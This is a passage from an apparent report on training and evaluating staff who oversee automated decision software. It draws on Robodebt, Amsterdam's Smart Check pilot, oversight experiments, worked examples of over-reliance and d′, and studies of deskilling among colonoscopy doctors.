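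The meeting changes who is responsible. Devitt distinguishes negligence, where a person does not consider the likely harm, from recklessness, where she foresees it and does nothing. Before the meeting, a manager may not know that the software is wrong about seasonal workers. If she has seen the figures and leaves the automatic suspensions running, her conduct is closer to recklessness. A written record of who saw which evidence therefore protects caseworkers, and it may also be why some managers would rather not hold the meeting.

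### Who chose the goal

Software could be lawful and accurate, with no difference in accuracy between groups, and still serve a goal that people reject. For example, a city that buys software to find overpaid claimants has chosen not to look for underpaid ones, although the same records might reveal both. Caseworkers may be the first to notice this, but the decision belongs to elected councillors, who can be held to account for it. A caseworker who quietly ignores flags because she disagrees with the policy is replacing the councillors' decision with her own.

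Approval by elected politicians means little unless they knew what they were approving. Councillors who voted for "better fraud detection" may not have known that the software would suspend payments before anyone checked the case. Staff can reasonably ask whether the councillors approved the method as well as the aim.

Claimants may also want to contest more than their own results. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, cite earlier work in which people wanted to challenge a system's goals or the decision to automate at all. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that an Amsterdam system had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. Participants wanted to talk to officials to make sense of the decision, get support from other people in the same position, and find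 out who was responsible. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting such systems takes cooperation between citizens, officials and outside advisers, not just individual appeals.

The scenario was hypothetical, and people with homes to let may find it easier to deal with officials than people who need help with their rent do. That makes it more important for the meeting to include someone claimants have chosen, such as a delegate from a tenants' group, and not just a manager speaking for them. The delegate needs the figures in advance and someone independent to explain them. If she first sees them at the meeting, she will have little chance of disputing the vendor's account.

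### An exercise with 1,000 flagged claims

Staff can practise all this on an invented case. In the exercise, the second city's software has flagged 1,000 claims and suspended payment on all of them. Caseworkers have checked every claim and found that 300 flags were wrong. The wrongly flagged claimants include 80 of the 400 with one regular job and 220 of the 600 with seasonal or short-term jobs.

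The trainer first gives the group only the overall share of wrong flags, which is 30%. This is well above the 20% that the vendor promised, and some participants will already want to stop. The trainer then gives them the breakdown, which is 20% for people with regular jobs, exactly as the vendor promised, and about 37% for people with irregular ones. With numbers this large, a gap of 17 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance.

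Participants should then ask what data is missing. These percentages describe only flagged people, so participants also need the number of honest claimants in each group. If the city has 8,000 honest claimants with regular jobs and 2,000 with irregular ones, the software wrongly flagged 1% of the first group and 11% of the second. If it instead has 22,000 honest claimants with irregular jobs, the software wrongly flagged 1% of both groups. The second possibility would not excuse the 220 errors, but it would weaken the claim that the software singles out people with irregular jobs.

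Next, the trainer hands out two short memos. In the first, the city's lawyer advises that a flag allows the office to request documents, but that only an official who has found misreporting may suspend a payment. According to the second, the council approved the software to save money and never discussed underpayments or consulted claimants. The group now has grounds for several actions.

| Kind of question | What the group knows | Action it supports |
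|---|---|---|
| Legal | No official made a finding before the software suspended the payments | Reverse all 1,000 suspensions, including those of the 700 people who misreported, and use flags only to request documents |
| Ethical | 220 of the 300 wrong flags fell on people with irregular jobs | Restore those payments first, compensate people for losses, and stop using the software on irregular incomes until the vendor fixes it |
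| Political | The council chose savings as the goal without hearing from claimants | Ask the council to decide in public whether to keep the software, and whether it should also look for underpayments |

These actions can conflict. Under the lawyer's advice, the office could keep flagging people with irregular jobs if it stopped the automatic suspensions. On ethical grounds, the group might stop flagging them, which would spare the 220 who are wrongly flagged but lose 380 of the 700 correct flags. A better way to calculate irregular incomes might avoid that choice. If it removed 125 of the 220 wrong flags and kept all the correct ones, the share of wrong flags would be 20% in both groups. But the council could still reject the software, however accurate it is.

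Participants should write down their own view before the discussion, and the head of the office should speak last, since staff who have heard her opinion may withhold contrary evidence. The exercise ends with a written decision to continue, restrict or suspend use of the system. The decision should give reasons, name the people the office will inform, and set a review date. If a group agrees only to "monitor the situation", the suspensions stay in force, and the trainer can ask who will tell the 300 tenants.

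### Robodebt

Staff in Australia raised legal and ethical objections to a real scheme of this kind, Robodebt, but it continued. It ran in successive versions from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Officials had long compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients reported, and used mismatches to select files for an officer to review. Under Robodebt, software divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. If that figure exceeded the income they had reported while on benefits, they had to show that it was wrong or repay part of the benefits.

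This was the same mistake that credited Ana, the hotel cleaner, with income in November, and it made people who had truthfully reported earning nothing look like liars. The calculation worked for people with steady earnings, but many recipients' earnings were irregular.

Officials knew of problems before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, also had reservations that year about the lack of testing. Yet the Royal Commission found that the proposal a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The politicians had chosen the goal of recovering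 overpayments but had not been shown the method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

By the end of 2016, the public was complaining about inaccurate debts. The Department of Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 and used the pause to make it work better for recipients, but kept the averaging. That month the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance, knew this was wrong. She wrote back that Campbell was "being misled", The Canberra Times reports. She also alleged that the agency was in effect stealing from its customers, according to The Northern Daily Leader. The Royal Commission found that Campbell was uninterested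 in hearing about problems.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Averaging resumed in August 2017 and continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it were unlawful. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

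Investigators have since held some senior people responsible. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers and by creating a culture that prevented scrutiny (The New Daily, 2024). SBS adds that he found 13 breaches by her successor and others by ten officials he did not name. The anti-corruption body, applying a different test, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated and none by the other four, including Campbell.

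Taylor did what a course on deliberation would teach. She noticed that the error was general, explained it and took it to the person who could stop it. The lawyers' doubts were also sound, but *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) blames the heads of in-house legal teams for not passing them on. Better debating skills would have made little difference to a Cabinet committee and an Ombudsman who lacked the evidence. An office can reduce this danger by letting caseworkers and lawyers address the meeting directly instead of having a manager summarise their views.

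The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed similar remedies. It recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to feedback from frontline staff, and that senior staff spend time in frontline jobs. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they did not, which makes it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, fully or in principle, in November 2023, according to Services Australia.

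### Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped a welfare system much earlier. Its Smart Check model assessed applications for social assistance and selected some for further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, the model learned from historical data, used 15 data points and passed its selections to an employee to check. The city analysed the model for bias across characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth. It also committed to deciding after a pilot whether this way of working was better for residents.

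The first version produced biased results in testing, and the city revised it. According to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the revised model still showed some biases, including one against women, when the city tried it on real applications, and the city abandoned it. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The reporters could check this themselves because the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

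The bias may have moved from one group to another. Mark writes in the blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the model at first wrongly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. The post is a weak source for this detail, but it is consistent with the bias against women in the pilot. A trainer could add a similar repair to the exercise, in which the vendor offers a new version that wrongly flags 130 of the 400 people with regular jobs and 150 of the 600 with irregular ones. Total wrong flags fall only from 300 to 280, and people with regular jobs are now wrongly flagged at a higher rate, 32.5% against 25%. Participants who had asked only for fewer errors among people with irregular jobs would have to accept the new version.

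Amsterdam had set a decision point, collected results by group and was willing to act on them. It also had less to lose, because Smart Check was still a pilot, whereas Australia's government had launched Robodebt hoping to save billions of dollars. Better deliberation therefore does not fully explain the different outcome. Amsterdam dropped its model because of bias and poor results, which left open the political question of whether a city should use such software on welfare applicants. The pilot also involved real applicants, some of whom may have been investigated because of a bias the city was still trying to measure.

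### Professionals who knew that the software discriminated

Both the exercise and the Amsterdam pilot depend on people acting once they learn that a system is unfair. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested something close to this in its experiment with recruitment and lending professionals, who followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany first added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform.

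The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. They told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

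The warning did not make participants more likely to resist the AI's advice, although neither group followed it very closely. When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The advice still influenced the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those using the fair AI showed no such preference and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy unit, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

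Participants had a financial reason to ignore the warning. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than they did by making their own choices, so resisting the discriminatory advice could lose them money. Many workplaces offer similar incentives, which makes the experiment more realistic, but the results do not show how people behave when their employer rewards fairness. Participants also had no training and no way to question the system, and could only pick one applicant or the other. The experiment shows that a warning has little effect under these conditions, but it did not test what a meeting with the power to suspend the system would do.

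Thirteen volunteers interviewed after the experiment saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. This sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the interviews suggest that a course which only explains discrimination would leave such people waiting for their employer's permission to act. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations set clear guidelines for overriding, reinforce fairness norms through training and monitor the decisions people make with AI.

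### Where management will not listen

Managers can discourage objections without forbidding them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them, because this reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. They also describe doctors who hesitate to depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system for monitoring prescriptions, in case it marks them as overprescribers. These people already see the problem, so teaching them to see it more clearly would add to their discomfort without changing the risks of speaking up.

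Training can still teach staff in this position to keep dated records of what they reported, to put legal doubts in writing, and to know which ombudsman, regulator or union will take a complaint and what protection the law gives them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* draws on research that distinguishes whistleblowing through official channels from informal challenges among colleagues. When the official channel is closed, colleagues can compare cases informally, as long as they respect claimants' privacy. All of these steps carry risk. Macdonald reports that some of the public servants who told the Royal Commission they had felt silenced over Robodebt ended up leaving the public service.

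A course can also do harm in such a workplace. If managers can point out that every caseworker has learned to challenge the software, they can more easily blame a caseworker who did not challenge it. Green's worry about human oversight therefore applies to training too. No experiment has tested whether a course in deliberation makes an organisation more likely to suspend a bad system, so an employer should not assume that the benefit outweighs this risk.

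Starting with the managers makes more sense. Before paying for a course, the second city could ask the head of the office to sign a rule that automatic suspensions stop whenever a monthly check finds 16 or more wrong flags in 50, and restart only after she has given the council written reasons. She would then have to justify continuing the suspensions, instead of staff having to persuade her to stop them. If she refuses to sign, her refusal reveals a problem in the office that staff training would not fix, and the council should deal with it before sending any caseworkers on a course.

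## Testing whether the training worked

To check whether the training worked, employers usually look at feedback forms, surveys of how much staff trust the software, or how often staff override it. A course could do well on all three and still leave operators accepting as many wrong outputs as before.

Feedback forms record whether people liked a course, but the meal experiment suggests that staff may dislike a course that helps them. Asking staff how much they trust a system is no better a test. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it mainly because it agrees with them. It is also unclear whether training should raise or lower trust, since less trust in a good system could mean the course failed. Counting overrides measures what people did, but the count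 includes overrides of correct output.

### Two hundred cases and two courses

Suppose a group of operators answers 200 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right on 160 and wrong on 40. Before any training, they accept 152 of the correct outputs and 28 of the wrong ones. An evaluator can work out four measures from these counts:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong outputs that operators accept, here 28 of 40, or 70%.
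- **Under-reliance** is the share of correct outputs that they reject, here 8 of 160, or 5%.
- **Final accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so the operators are right on 152 + 12 = 164 cases, or 82%.
- **Discrimination**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

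The formula for discrimination is d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted). The z-score converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. These operators accept 95% of correct outputs, which gives a z-score of 1.645, and 70% of wrong ones, which gives 0.524, so their d′ is about 1.12. People who accepted correct and wrong outputs at the same rate would have a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they were.

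Now suppose that some of the operators take course A, others take course B, and each group then answers 200 similar questions.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 160 | 152 | 120 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Right decisions | 152 + 12 = 164 (82%) | 120 + 20 = 140 (70%) | 150 + 28 = 178 (89%) |
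| z-scores | 1.645 and 0.524 | 0.674 and 0 | 1.534 and −0.524 |
| d′ | 1.12 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| Overrides | 20 | 60 | 38 |

An employer who counted overrides would choose course A, which tripled them. Course A also reduced over-reliance, with graduates accepting eight fewer wrong outputs, but they also accepted 32 fewer correct ones, and their accuracy fell below the 80% they would have had by accepting everything. They had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious. With their earlier ability, they would have accepted about 139 correct outputs while accepting only 20 wrong ones. Course B's graduates accepted 16 fewer wrong outputs and only two fewer correct ones.

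Accuracy depends on how often the aid is wrong, as well as on the people using it. At the acceptance rates in the table, course A would raise accuracy if the aid were wrong more than half the time. In the benefits office, where two flags in three are wrong, it would raise accuracy from about 52% to 58%, even though d′ fell. Neither accuracy nor d′ accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does, so an evaluator should also report both error rates. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. An evaluator who left out under-reliance could easily mistake course A for a success.

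For tasks with more than two possible answers, the evaluator also has to record the final answer. A caseworker may rightly reject the software's figure of €800 and then enter a wrong figure of her own.

Some researchers also ask people for an answer before showing them the output. The researchers can then count how often someone who was wrong switches to correct advice (relative AI reliance), and how often someone who was right resists wrong advice (relative self-reliance). This leaves out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, which show little about the influence of the advice. But answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, as in the meal experiment. An employer should test people this way only if they also answer first at work, because otherwise the results may overstate how well they do there.

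### Following more advice without judging it better

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show how a rise in accuracy can mislead. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right about three-quarters of the time. The simplest display gave only the AI's overall verdict. The richest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, and explained all three verdicts.

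Accuracy was 61.8% with the simplest display and 66.9% with the richest. Many employers would have been satisfied with that gain from a course, but most of it evidently came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. With the richest display, they followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told correct advice from wrong, of about 0.31 for the simplest display and 0.38 for the richest. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in judgment. Accepting all the advice would have given an accuracy of about 75%, higher than participants achieved with either display.

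Much of the extra agreement came when the AI reached the same verdict from the photographs as from the specifications. In those cases, showing people the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed.

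Mishra and colleagues tested displays rather than courses, and their participants were not car dealers and never learned whether they had been right. A course could still have the same effect. If an hour-long explanation of how the software works makes caseworkers more comfortable with it, they may accept more of its output, both good and bad.

### A test with an untrained group

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train 40 radiologists to question their AI software's output. The hospitals could choose 20 at random to take the course now while the other 20 wait. If all 40 took it at once, the hospitals couldn't tell whether a change in the test results came from the course or from a software update, a quieter month or practice with the test.

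Over several weeks, each radiologist would then receive ten old scans with seeded errors and ten with correct output, mixed in among about 500 new ones. The hospitals must already know what was wrong with those patients, and must hide the dates so that radiologists cannot tell which scans are old. Some of the seeded errors should be tumours left unmarked on the image, because a test with only false marks would not measure omission errors. The errors should also differ from those in the course, because radiologists may otherwise catch them from memory.

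The radiologists should take the test during ordinary shifts, with the usual queue and interruptions. Testing them in a quiet room with 20 scans and a warning to look carefully would show what they can do, which may be much better than what they normally do. Errors should also be rare in the test. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people check less when an aid is constantly accurate, so radiologists who catch half the errors in a test full of them may catch fewer at work.

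With 20 radiologists in each group, the hospitals would have 200 seeded errors per group. If untrained radiologists accept 70% of wrong outputs and trained ones 50%, about 93 errors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if every answer were independent. The extra errors are useful because answers from the same radiologist won't be independent: a careless reader is careless about many scans. Before the test begins, the hospitals should also write down how large a rise in under-reliance they would tolerate, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that whatever happened was acceptable.

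The hospitals should repeat the test after six months with new scans. The comparison requires an untrained group, so the radiologists in the waiting group could not take the course until then. That delay is reasonable while nobody knows whether the course works. If the first test shows a large benefit, the hospitals should probably train everyone and accept a weaker follow-up.

The benefits office could run the test without planting errors, because two in three of its flags are already wrong. Fifteen claims drawn at random from its queue would contain about ten wrong flags. An experienced reviewer could recheck those claims without knowing which caseworkers had taken the course. Using real claims also means that nobody has to pose as the payroll clerk if a caseworker phones the employer. However, the reviewer can be wrong about a real claim, whereas the person who plants an error knows the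 right answer.

Employers should test their own staff, whichever method they use. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so the results may not carry over to people who do the job every day.

### What ten errors show about one person

Managers may want to use the same test to decide which radiologists are safe to work with the software. Suppose a radiologist accepts three of her ten seeded errors. That is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If she normally accepted 7% of wrong outputs, she would have about a one-in-40 chance of accepting three or more out of ten, and if she normally accepted 65%, she would have about the same chance of accepting three or fewer.

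A colleague who accepts six of ten seeded errors has an interval of about 26% to 88%, so the test doesn't establish which of them is more careful. Even a perfect score is compatible with accepting up to 31% of wrong outputs. If the radiologist accepted 30 of 100 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%. But seeding 100 errors at a rate of ten every few weeks would take most of a year, and the radiologist's habits or the software might change during that time.

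Values of d′ for individuals are even less reliable. If a radiologist accepts none of the ten errors she is shown, the z-score for her rate of accepting errors is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. Analysts usually correct for this by adding half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, but with so few errors the correction changes the result considerably. Ten errors are enough to start a conversation with a radiologist about what she overlooked and why, but too few to justify passing, failing, certifying or disciplining anyone.

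### Planting errors in live work

A planted error can hurt somebody if the operator accepts it and the system acts on it. The hospitals' test avoids this because the old scans belong to patients whose diagnosis is settled, and the new reports aren't sent to anyone. The hospitals should never put a false result on a current patient's scan, even if someone plans to correct it within the hour, because whoever is meant to correct it may be ill or called away. A bank could plant payments between accounts that don't exist. An office that plants an invented claim needs to make sure that no letter goes out about it and that nobody later mistakes it for a real claim in the records.

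Planted cases also take time away from real people's cases, which would be hard to justify in an office that is already 300 hours short. Operators who know about the tests may also start to treat strange cases as tests. A radiologist who thinks "this must be one of the planted ones" and moves on could miss a real tumour. Airport security staff face the same risk when software projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The software shows them whether the weapon was fictional as soon as they respond, so they aren't left wondering. The hospitals could do the same once a radiologist has signed her report, but radiologists would also learn from the immediate feedback, which would make the test less useful for measuring the effect of the course alone.

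A fair compromise is to tell staff, and their union if they have one, that planted cases will appear during a certain period, who will see the results, and that the results will not affect anyone's pay or job. Keeping the whole scheme secret would give a more accurate measurement, because nobody would be on guard, but it would deceive staff whom the employer is asking to report problems honestly, and they would be less likely to do so after finding out. The warning may make people more careful for a while. Because it applies equally to trained and untrained radiologists, the comparison between them is still informative, but both groups may perform better than usual.

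### Fading, and updates to the software

Skitka's experiments and the Berlin ones were too short to show whether people still check an aid's output months after a course.

Some evidence suggests that they will check less. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 university students steer a simulated drone while an aid announced whether four photographs contained a threat. The students could see only one screen at a time, so looking at the photographs meant neglecting the steering. The aid's alarms were correct 70% of the time and its all-clears 84% of the time, and the students learned their results after each of 100 ten-second trials. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alarms they acted on without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. For all-clears, the share rose from 44% to 65%.

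Part of this drift made sense, because the students' steering improved and their scores for finding threats stayed about the same, so they lost little by checking less. But nobody had trained them to check, and the experiment took only one session, so it shows how habits form with an unreliable aid but not how fast the effects of a course wear off. The students also differed widely. By the end, 16 of them acted on more than nine alarms in ten without looking and 15 did so for fewer than one in ten, so hardly anyone behaved like the average student. An evaluator should therefore look at how results vary across operators, since a course may have changed half of them completely and the rest not at all.

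To measure how much of the training's effect fades, an employer has to compare trained and untrained staff again some months later. Suppose that course B's graduates accept 12 of 40 wrong outputs just after the course and 20 of 40 six months later, while untrained colleagues accept 28 both times. Half of the benefit is gone. If the untrained colleagues instead learn from mistakes on the job and also accept 20 at six months, none of the benefit is left. The employer could not tell these two cases apart by testing only the graduates, because their results are the same in both.

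A software update causes a different problem, which a refresher on the old material would make worse. Suppose the vendor of the benefits software stops averaging seasonal workers' earnings. Caseworkers who have learned to distrust flags on seasonal workers may keep clearing them, although more of these flags are now right. The update may also have introduced an error that nobody has taught them to look for. To find out which problem it has, the office can include both old and new kinds of error in its next test. Caseworkers who miss the old kinds again need practice, while those who catch them but miss the new ones, or reject output that has become correct, need new material.

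The office could prepare that material before the update goes live by running both versions of the software on last month's claims and examining only those where the results differ. If 40 of the 900 flags change, six caseworkers could check them in a day or so and keep the most instructive for the refresher. It makes sense to tie refreshers to updates and test results, because an annual course may come eleven months too late.

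### Working without the aid

Operators who use an aid every day may also get worse at doing the work without it, as Mitchell and colleagues warn about people who oversee agents. They would then struggle whenever the aid was down. A test with the aid switched on may not reveal this loss of skill, because the aid makes up for it on every case it gets right.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers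 could compare unaided examinations before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall may not be due to the AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and a changing mix of cases as other possible explanations. Not every measure got worse. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, and doctors found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one.

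Even if the AI was responsible, it is hard to believe that doctors with 28 years of experience lost their skill in three months. They may have paid less attention on the days without AI because they had grown used to seeing a box around anything suspicious. Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe a possible negative effect on doctors' behaviour. The difference matters for training because lost skill takes practice to rebuild, while a reminder or a change of routine might be enough to restore attention.

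A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The gain between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, so AI apparently helped the less experienced doctors while they used it without improving their own skill much.

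The odds that an experienced Norwegian doctor would find a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed (interval from 24% lower to 12% higher), in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 31% lower. The Norwegian result counts against a fall as large as the Polish one, but a smaller fall is still possible. The comparison is rough because one study counted polyps and the other adenomas, and because the Norwegian doctors used AI for one continuous period instead of on alternating days. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each after the AI was removed, too few to say much about them.

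*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third study, which followed 53 doctors for three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates showed no significant change. That study was not randomised either. Together, these results make loss of skill a risk worth measuring, but they do not show that working with AI usually causes it.

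Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose regular "AI-off" assessments in which trainee surgeons would reach their own diagnosis and plan before seeing the software's. The idea comes partly from aviation, where American regulators urge airlines to keep up pilots' manual flying. The paper is an editorial and reports no experiment, but the assessments would be useful as measurements even if they had no effect on skill.

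An employer needs to make the first of these measurements before introducing the aid, because afterwards it may have affected everyone's skill. After that, the employer can spread the test over ordinary work. If each caseworker in the benefits office assesses two claims a week without the software, she will complete about 100 in a year, and a second person can recheck some of them. Her results would still be uncertain, but much less so than a score out of ten.
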